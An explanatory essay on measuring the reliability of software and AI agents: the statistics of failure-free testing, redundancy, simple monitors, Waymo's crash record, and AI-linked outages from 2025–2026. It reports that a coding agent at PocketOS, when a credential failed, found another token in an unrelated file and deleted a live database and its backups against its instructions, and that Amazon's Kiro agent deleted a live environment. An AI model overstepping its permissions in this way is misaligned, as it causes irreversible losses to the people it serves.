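Showing that a system meets aviation's target would take three billion hours of failure-free testing by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight on one aircraft. A thousand aircraft would still need more than 300 years.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion from a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a tester would wait on average to see one failure. The answer was 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that test budgets for such expensive systems rarely cover more than ten units.

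Speeding up the test helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A developer can speed up tests of a refund agent by running many copies at once, because each request is a separate job. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. They say the question then is whether the test software, and the program that judges the answers, can be trusted. The airline benchmark with errors in 24 of its 50 tasks shows that this is a real concern. If the judging program applies a refund rule wrongly in the same way as the agent, 30 million results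 marked correct would not reveal the mistake.

Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and forecast reliability from the trend. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper has data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected wait for the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six experimental programs and found that removing the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

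Both calculations also assume that every fix works. A bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

### Ways round the limit

#### Redundancy

Engineers make reliable hardware from less reliable parts by adding spares, and the same idea seems to suit software. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version errs on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, at least two versions will err together on about three inputs in a trillion, and nobody would have to test anything beyond the one-in-a-million level.

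The calculation fails if the versions tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Testing can't rule out these joint failures when they are very rare. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent failures would coincide about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably produce no joint failure.

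Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that redundancy brings some gain over a single version. But a bank that runs a second AI model alongside the first can't multiply their error rates to get the chance that both fail, especially if the two were trained on much of the same text.

#### Simple monitors

A more promising approach is to lower the reliability required of the complicated part. The bank could put a monitor, a short conventional program, between its agent and the payment system to block any refund above $1,000. Suppose the agent wrongly tries to pay more than that on one request in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such payment in 10,000. If the two fail independently, an oversized refund gets through once in ten million requests, or about once every three years. The bank can support the two separate claims with 3,000 and 30,000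 failure-free tests, whereas testing the combined claim directly would take 30 million. The monitor is also easy to test because the right answer is obvious.

Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Any stricter requirement had to be met with separate protection. Their 2011 article says that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

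A monitor can only enforce rules that someone can state simply. For example, a $1,000 limit on refunds would not stop a $60 refund to the wrong customer. The agent and the monitor must also be independent. If both read the amount from the same faulty record, the error will make both fail.

#### Proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test can. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should design life-critical systems from the start so that formal proof is manageable. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. By 2011, nobody had collected good evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false in practice.

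Programmers could prove that the refund agent's payment software never refunds the same transaction twice, but not that the agent always recognises a customer who deserves a refund. Nobody has defined precisely enough which customers deserve one.

#### Safety cases and safety integrity levels

Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They break the main claim into smaller claims about individual hazards and attach evidence to each. Readers can then see which claims have strong support and which depend on assumptions.

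The combined evidence is stronger than any one part, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. Suppose a company's development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten previous projects. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will also succeed is $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or about 92%. A long test without failures raises that confidence, but not to the level aviation's target requires.

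Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect would stop using probabilities for design faults and simply insist on better practice. But the 2011 article argues persuasively that deciding which practice is better requires asking which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about frequencies.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own permitted failure rate and recommended development practices. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 requires fewer than one failure in ten demands. The limit is ten times lower at each higher level, so SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 10,000. For equipment that works continuously, SIL 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

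By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support a SIL 4 claim for the shutdown system, but a continuous system would need about 34,000 years without one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Developers therefore depend heavily on the recommended practices. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still disagreed about what following those practices proved. A SIL label on software is good evidence that its developers took care, but it does not measure how often the software fails.

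### Why the count is less reliable for AI

The rule of three works only if future tasks resemble the tested ones, failures are independent and the system stays the same. These conditions often don't hold for AI agents in ordinary use.

A reliability measurement applies to the environment in which it was made. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The refund desk's inputs change whenever the bank launches a new card, a merchant goes bankrupt or customers start pasting in complaints written by a chatbot, so a test with no failures in March is weak evidence of how the tool will handle a kind of claim that first appears in June.

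Failures also cluster. A fraudster who finds wording that gets a refund will use it again. Or suppose an outdated rules file causes one disastrous day in every 90. A three-day test covers 30,000 requests but has about a 97% chance of missing that day. Requests on the same day depend on the same file, so they aren't independent tests of it, and the bank has a sample of only three days. To show that fewer than one day in 100 goes badly, the bank would need about 300 days with no bad ones.

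The count of checked requests restarts with each new model version. If clerks check 100 requests a day, they need 300 days to reach 30,000, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than five months after GPT-5.2. Some confidence may carry over if the new version closely resembles the old one, but nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two systems are, a problem Littlewood and Strigini raise about software in general.

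The bank can reduce this work by running both versions on the same old requests. When the versions make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their error rates must come from the requests on which they disagree. If they agree on 98% of 30,000 requests, clerks need to examine only 600. This shows whether the new version is better or worse on those 600, but it doesn't find the mistakes that both versions make.

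### Comparing AI with the people it replaces

It may be unfair to require no more than one failure in a billion hours if the people now doing the job fail much more often. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Waiting for proof that the robot is nearly perfect would leave patients with the greater risk.

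A human standard is also easier to test against when human failures are common. The best example is Waymo, a driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, that means about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a gap too large for luck to plausibly explain.

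Bias might explain part of the reduction. Waymo adjusts the figure for human drivers upwards because an estimated 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag are a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust the figure for them, and they also fell by 82%.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still substantial benefit. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's analysis finds 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds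 of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but "82% safer" is too simple a summary. On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the city streets they use.

Waymo compares its safety record with an average for all local drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. It says it does this because it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and because nobody has good figures for how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful professional driver would want to know which of those two is safer, but the public data can't show that.

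#### What the average leaves out

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said neither incident caused a collision or an injury, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

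The ban and the 82% figure are compatible. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company had driven too few freeway miles to compare, so the figure doesn't directly measure freeway safety. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash.

Even an average that included freeways could hide this kind of failure. A car meets a closed lane only occasionally, so it could handle closures badly and still have an excellent record over millions of miles. Showing that the cars mishandle fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures handled correctly, however many ordinary miles the cars had driven.

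Waymo first paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The cars still entered construction zones, according to the department. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its main safety record were driven by versions that no longer exist. Waymo pools data from all its versions because smaller groups would give weaker statistics. It adds that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that it assesses each new version separately before release.

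Fatal crashes are so rare that, even after 271 million miles, Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. By the rule of three, no fatal crashes over that distance would show only, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once in about 90 million miles.

#### How much better than people

Reimer thinks robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Waymo answers the demand for perfection by citing a modelling study from the research organisation RAND, which found that introducing driverless cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for better ones, even if the cars were only slightly safer than people at first. On Waymo's figures, waiting would have meant about 840 more injury crashes over the distance its cars have already driven. That is a strong argument for using the cars where they have a good record,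 but it doesn't justify sending them into conditions where they have repeatedly failed.

The bank still has good reason to ask for more than a slightly better average, because human mistakes are mostly separate, while copies of one AI system can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose its clerks get 50 of 10,000 daily refund decisions wrong (0.5%), and its agent would get 30 wrong on an ordinary day (0.3%). The bank would need to check about 16,000 decisions from each to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and the agent would then look safer. But if an outdated rules file spoils all 10,000 decisions on one day a year, the agent's average rises by about 27 mistakes a day to about 57, which is worse than the clerks' average. A comparison over a few weeks would probably miss that day.

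## Outages in which AI tools played a part

Since late 2025, people have linked AI to several serious outages. News reports tend to call them all "AI outages", but the cases differ in what the AI did:

- An AI agent took the damaging action itself, as at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026.
- A person acted on an AI tool's advice, as in one of the incidents that Amazon's retail engineers reviewed in March 2026. Outages from code that someone wrote with an AI tool's help would belong here too.
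- Staff hurried to repair a security flaw that an AI model had found, and the repair broke something. Some of the trouble at US banks in November 2026 probably fits this description.
- AI had no known part, although people suspected one. The grounding of US flights and the failure of Microsoft 365, also in November 2026, are examples.

Most outages result from several faults, each of them necessary, so asking whether AI caused an outage rarely settles much. It is more useful to ask whether a person with the same access could have done the same damage, and whether the tool made the damage faster or more likely. If a person could have done it, the organisation had a fault before the AI tool arrived. Companies often defend an AI tool by pointing out that a person could have made the same mistake. That is usually true, but the risk is greater if an agent makes the mistake once a month and people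 make it once in ten years.

### Two agents with too much access

In December 2025 a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, was disrupted for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, the servers and settings the service ran on.

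In a published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which is a named set of permissions. It said the role gave the engineer broader access than intended, and the agent inherited that access. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand. It added that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to production.

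These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny that its agent was involved, and the *Financial Times* did not deny that the engineer had too much access. That access made the deletion possible, and a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but the agent probably made the deletion more likely. Deleting everything and starting again is often a sensible way to repair a test copy, since it is quick and nobody loses anything, but an experienced engineer knows that it is a terrible way to repair a system customers are using. Nobody has published how often Kiro or Amazon's engineers attempt such deletions, so the size of the increase is unknown.

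PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms, lost much more. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, said the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job on a test copy of the system when a credential failed to work. It looked for another, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to delete a storage volume holding live data at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so those were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

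The credential was an API token, a long password that lets software give commands to a service. Crane said that PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses and had no idea it could also delete storage. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the customer's agent held a token with full permissions and that Railway carries out a delete request from anyone who presents valid credentials. Crane and Cooper both describe the token as PocketOS's own, but they differ on whether PocketOS should have known how powerful it was or Railway should have offered a weaker one. Cooper also said that the agent had used an older route into Railway's systems, which lacked the delay built into Railway's other delete commands, and that Railway had since added the delay.

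A person holding the token could have deleted the database with the same single command. But they would first have had to come across the token in an unrelated file, decide to use it for a different job, and run the command without considering what the volume contained. Agents search files quickly and tend to try another method when one fails, which is much of what makes them useful. The speed also mattered, because a supervisor who can halt an agent has no real chance of doing so in nine seconds.

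### Permissions, deletions and backups

Four weaknesses turned one bad command at PocketOS into a disaster, and each has a standard remedy that is much older than AI agents.

| Weakness | How it appeared at PocketOS | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | A token for managing web addresses could also delete storage | Limit each credential to the actions and systems that its job needs |
| No separation of test from live | An agent working on the test copy could reach the live database | Keep live systems in a separate account, with credentials the agent cannot read |
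| Irreversible commands | One request deleted the volume at once | Delay deletions for some days, and make a second person approve them |
| Reachable backups | The backups were in the volume that the agent deleted | Store copies elsewhere, under credentials that the agent does not have |

The AWS disruption involved at least the first weakness, and Amazon now requires a second person to review changes by an engineer's agent before they reach the live system.

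The list does not include written instructions. Crane said the agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless asked. Instructions only change how likely an agent is to do something, so an organisation also needs permissions that block such commands when the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

The controls are valuable, but one bad credential can easily undo them. If an agent does 100 tasks a day and sends a delete command to the wrong system once in every 10,000 tasks, it will make that mistake every 100 days on average.

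- If a person has to approve each deletion and catches nine mistakes in ten, a wrong deletion goes through once in 1,000 days.
- If separate backups then restore the data 99 times in 100, the organisation loses data for good once in 100,000 days, or about once in 270 years.
- If the agent's credential can also delete the backups, the second protection disappears, and permanent losses come once in 1,000 days, which is less than three years.
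- If the same credential lets the agent skip the approval as well, they come every 100 days.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several components that were meant to back each other up. At PocketOS, that fault was the token. Counting safeguards is therefore less informative than asking which would still work if the agent used the most powerful credential it could find.

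People drop these controls because they add work and expense. An engineer with a narrow credential has to request a new one whenever the task changes, someone has to spend time on approvals, and delayed deletion means paying to store unwanted data. But most of an agent's work deletes nothing, so an organisation can require approval only for the few commands it cannot undo.

The bank's refund desk has similar weaknesses. Its agent needs to read transactions and pay refunds up to a limit, but it doesn't need to change that limit, edit the rules file or alter the log of its own payments. A payment is also harder to reverse than most database changes, so holding refunds above $200 for an hour would give the bank time to cancel mistaken ones, just as delayed deletion gives a cloud company time to recover data.

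### Amazon's shopping site and an outdated wiki page

On 5 March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours, and many customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed a software deployment. Five days later the *Financial Times* reported that the company's retail engineers were meeting to discuss a run of outages. An internal briefing note had listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors.

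Amazon said in a published correction that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page.

Amazon has the logs, and its correction is more specific than the briefing note. But Amazon also sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to keep the count of AI-related outages low. The briefing note was not written for customers, but it was written before the reviews were complete. The published evidence does not show that AI-written code caused the six-hour failure, and the only established link between AI and this run of outages is one piece of bad advice.

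The engineer could have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. But opening the page would have shown that it was old. Readers of a wiki can see when a page was last edited, whether it mentions systems the company has retired, and whether a colleague has asked if it is still right. A tool that condenses the page into a confident paragraph can leave all of that out. The engineer may also never look for a second source, because the answer reads as though it already draws on several. AI could plausibly make an old kind of mistake more common in this way, but one incident can't show that it does.

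Companies can reduce this risk by deleting or labelling outdated pages and having the tool show the date and location of its sources. They can also require engineers to try the advice on a small part of the system first, which works equally well against bad advice from a colleague. Separate research examines whether reviewers catch mistakes in AI-written code.

### A crowded week in November 2026

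Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software, failed on Thursday 12 November 2026. The next day, the FAA halted departures across the United States. The following week, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, United Airlines and the National Security Agency all had problems. Because the failures came so close together, people looked for a single explanation, and AI was the obvious candidate.

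The run of outages was less unusual than it felt. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failing services. Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Problem reports measure how many people complain, not how many services fail, and a single email service failure can affect millions of people.

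If major outages arrive independently at five every 30 days, a given week has 1.17 of them on average. The chance of three or more in a week is then

$$1 - e^{-1.17}\left(1 + 1.17 + \frac{1.17^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.11,$$

so it should happen about one week in nine. Three large failures in a week therefore don't need a common cause. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. The calculation can't rule out a link between particular outages, however, and the case for one is strongest at the banks.

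### The banks and the NSA

Security staff fix software flaws by installing patches, which are small changes to the code. AI models have become very good at finding flaws, and attackers can use similar models, so organisations have had many more patches to install and less time to test them. According to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

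By 18 November the *Washington Sun* had reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had privately told Congress that these patches had caused the outages. Ibbetson (2026), in *Inside the secret briefings*, retells the report, in which three people familiar with the conversations said patches had gone out so fast that they temporarily overwhelmed the systems. One congressional official said organisations were pushing through more patches at once than the system could take. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, and Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cover the same report. These articles all retell one story from three anonymous people, so they add little to each other as evidence.

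A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that the botched installation of patches was linked to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his staff could well have heard this from the agency, but they did not run the systems. On 24 November, Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed the recent glitches on real-time patching in response to AI and assured customers that their money was safe. Moynihan runs one of the affected banks and spoke on the record, but his explanation is fairly flattering because it presents the glitches as a side effect of diligence.

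#### The official denials

Most of the senior officials who seemed to contradict the briefings were addressing whether there had been a cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said he saw no signs of a coordinated one, and Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, was 98% certain that there had been none. Both statements are consistent with the claim about patches, since a faulty patch isn't an attack. Mullin came close to supporting that claim, as Tangermann notes, when he told reporters that "new technology" on top of very old computers had overwhelmed them. The day before, according to Walker, he had suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing.

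Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further and said there was no reason to believe that the incidents were linked. His statement conflicts with the claim that a rush of patching caused all of that week's incidents, but not with the narrower claim that patches broke some banks' systems and other faults caused the rest.

JPMorgan Chase said an internal software bug had delayed transactions involving other banks. Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) counts that explanation, along with those from the FAA and the NSA, as contradicting the *Washington Sun*. It rates the story's main claim misleading, and it rates the claim that AI-driven patching had become a new danger to old systems generally as unproven. The fact-check is right about the FAA, because nobody has tied the grounding of flights to a security patch. It is less clearly right about JPMorgan, since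 a bad patch can introduce an internal software bug. The fact-check also appeared six days before Betz reported Moynihan's explanation.

The link to patching is therefore probable at Bank of America, plausible at the NSA and unresolved at JPMorgan. The NSA link depends on second-hand accounts, and Crosscheck reads the agency's public explanation as contradicting them. For Wells Fargo, the only evidence is a general remark about banks from Warner's office.

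#### How patches that work can still cause an outage

The accounts describe at least two mechanisms. A single patch can be faulty or break another program that relied on the old behaviour. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that an AI tool finds a flaw in seconds without necessarily identifying what else a repair will break, and that the person approving the repair sees a recommendation but not the systems the repair would affect.

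Patches can also cause an outage when none of them is faulty. Installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which does no work while it restarts. If staff patch too many machines at the same time, the remaining machines may not be able to carry the load. Large batches also give changes more chances to interfere with each other. Ten patches form 45 pairs and 30 form 435, so tripling the batch multiplies the possible clashes by almost ten. When something breaks, staff have more patches to check before they know which one to reverse.

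People caused outages with rushed patches long before AI could find flaws, and people approved these ones. AI mainly changed how many patches there were and how urgent they seemed. Suppose a bank used to install 200 patches a month, of which one in 1,000 broke something important. That is one outage every five months. If AI triples the number of patches, the rate rises from 0.2 outages a month to 0.6. If staff also cut their testing, and two patches in 1,000 now break something, it rises to 1.2. The share of outages that would not have happened without the change is

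$$\frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1.2 - 0.2}{1.2} \approx 83\%.$$

In this example, AI discovery accounts for five outages in six, but an investigator who examined any one of them would find only an ordinary bad patch. Official explanations of single incidents therefore can't show whether AI is making outages more common. That would require counts of patches and failures from before and after the rush began.

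#### Whether the hurry was a mistake

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks some disruption is worth accepting. He told Forlini that closing a cracked bridge for repairs is disruptive but better than letting it collapse, and he expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying flaws. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, by contrast, told Walker he worries that organisations are removing cross-checks, tests and safeguards while pushing complex systems to run faster and cheaper.

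Which of them is right depends on the patch. Suppose a week of testing lowers the chance of an outage from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, and a break-in would cost ten times as much as an outage. The testing is then worthwhile only if attackers have less than a one in 10,000 chance of exploiting the flaw during that week. The bank should patch at once if attackers already know about the flaw and the machine faces the internet, but it can probably wait if the flaw is obscure and deep inside its network.

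As a middle course, the bank can install an urgent patch on 1% of its machines, watch them for an hour and then continue in stages, with a quick way back to the old version. This delays full protection by a few hours but catches most bad patches while they affect few customers. It would still miss a fault that makes all the machines fail only in rare conditions, which is roughly what happened to Microsoft.

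### The FAA ground stop

Instability began at the FAA at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November and spread across 17 of its 22 en route centers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page describes this as a precaution. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though not all were cancelled because of the halt. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) reports disruption to more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

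The explanations from everyone involved concern network equipment, though it was natural to suspect SMART, an AI tool for traffic managers that the FAA had extended to all 22 centers only days earlier. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been installing a new device at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA says that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds then destabilised its older equipment. Early findings pointed to El Dorado and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

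The companies disagree about who was at fault. On 30 November L3Harris said the investigation had found an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct traffic through a network. L3Harris also said that moving one circuit from copper wire to fiber had made the problem worse, and that it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new router, replied that the router had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. HPE also said it was not the manufacturer L3Harris had asked for new software (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The other router came from Cisco, which has declined to comment.

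On 1 December the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told the House of Representatives that a bad installation and a bad configuration had exposed a design flaw, which neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined at exactly the same time. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry who said that investigators had made no final determination. How much the configuration, the design and the equipment were each to blame is still in dispute, but none of these explanations involves AI.

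According to every account so far, people with access to the network caused this outage. This has happened on the same network before. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured.

The government pointed out that 68 similar devices had gone in without trouble. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 23. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 93% chance of 68 successes in a row, but replacing the FAA's roughly 2,000 old routers would still produce about two failures on average. The earlier installations were not strong evidence that the next one would be safe, particularly on a Friday afternoon in a network that air traffic control was using.

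Duffy faulted L3Harris for being slow to find the problem. Better monitoring would have shortened the halt, and detecting unusual traffic is one of the more promising uses of AI in such a network. An AI tool that could also disconnect sites automatically would need the same permission limits as the agent at PocketOS, since disconnecting the wrong radar could be worse than the flood of traffic.

### Microsoft's 24-hour cascade

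The Microsoft 365 failure began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, late morning on the US East Coast, and lasted until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises Microsoft's final report. Exchange Online, the email service, was affected most, and the severity varied by place and by hour. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the failure reached 74 countries. For a customer who lost service throughout, the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, about as much downtime as 99.9% availability allows over two years and nine months.

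Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives the cause as a latent defect in Windows. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used on its gateways, the servers through which users' requests reach their mailboxes. It made a gateway stop responding when its load rose. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) traces it to an update four months earlier. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms it was a dormant fault, and three conditions activated it together:

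1. Planned maintenance had taken some gateways out of service, which cut capacity by 14%.
2. Microsoft's systems had moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meetings service, onto the Exchange Online gateways.
3. North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft says the combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect. With the defect, some gateways stopped responding. The service then automatically moved their traffic to the remaining gateways, as designed. The extra load caused more gateways to stop, and their traffic moved in turn. Eventually, over 80% of the affected gateways were unresponsive.

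A made-up example shows why this kind of failure keeps growing once it starts. Suppose a service has 100 gateways, and one unit of traffic is one gateway's full load. A gateway can normally handle up to 100% load, but the defect makes it hang above 85%.

| Stage | Gateways working | Traffic | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hour | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Maintenance removes 14 gateways | 86 | 60 | 70% |
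| Traffic arrives from Teams | 86 | 66 | 77% |
| The daily peak | 86 | 75 | 87% |
| Ten gateways hang | 76 | 75 | 99% |
| Ten more hang | 66 | 75 | 114% |
| Over 80% have hung | 17 | 75 | 441% |

The defect allows a load just two points over the limit to start the collapse, in a sequence that would otherwise end at the daily peak with every gateway busy but working. By the time 20 gateways have hung, the rest have more traffic than even healthy machines could carry, so the failure would continue even without the defect.

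Recovery is slow for the same reason. If an engineer restarts one gateway, it returns to a load of more than 400% and hangs again. In the example, the service needs 89 working gateways to carry peak traffic below the 85% limit, and only 86 are available. Engineers would have to turn users away, wait for the peak to pass, bring back the gateways under maintenance or remove the defect. Walker describes a similar problem at Microsoft, where traffic overwhelmed the servers during recovery. Fong-Jones compares it to a broken traffic light, where cars back up, drivers turn into the side streets, and soon the whole district is stuck.

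Microsoft had tested the update before releasing it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said that the laboratory's simulated traffic and hardware had not matched the conditions the servers later faced. Four months in production without a failure would not have exposed the defect either if the three conditions never occurred together in that time. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, describes the defect as a bug that Microsoft had encountered before.

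This explanation doesn't require AI. Engineers have known about cascading failures for decades, and Fong-Jones told Walker that the recent outages had nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. If someone did write the July update with an AI tool, the incident would belong in the same group as Amazon's wiki page, but the useful remedies would still be testing with realistic traffic, keeping enough spare capacity for maintenance at peak hours, and having gateways refuse excess requests before they hang.

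Microsoft's list of affected services includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant. An office that had planned to use Copilot while email was down would have found it unreliable too.

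## Whether human and automated checks catch AI errors

Some of the changes that caused these outages had passed a check. Microsoft tested its July update in a laboratory, and bank staff approved the patches they installed. Organisations that let AI write code or settle claims usually rely on a reviewer, a set of tests or a second AI model to catch the tool's mistakes. How well this works depends on both how much work there is to check and how carefully it is checked.

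### Checking as a filter

As with wrong refunds, the number of errors that get past any check equals the number of outputs times the error rate times the share of errors the check misses.

Suppose a software team makes 100 changes a week, 1% of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. The team then adopts an AI tool that triples its output without raising the share of faulty changes. The reviewers have no more hours, so they skim and catch only half the faults.

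| | Before the AI tool | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 100 | 300 |
| Faulty changes (1%) | 1 | 3 |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 50% |
| Faults that get through | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The team used to let through about one fault every five weeks and now lets through three every two weeks, 7.5 times as many. The increase came from a tripling of output and a rise in the share of faults missed from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. To get back to one missed fault every five weeks at the current output, the reviewers would have to catch 93% of faults, up from the 80% they caught when they had a third of the work.

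The share of changes that fail rises only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Customers are affected by the total number of failures, so a company that tracks only the share will underestimate how much worse things have become for them.

### Code review when output doubles

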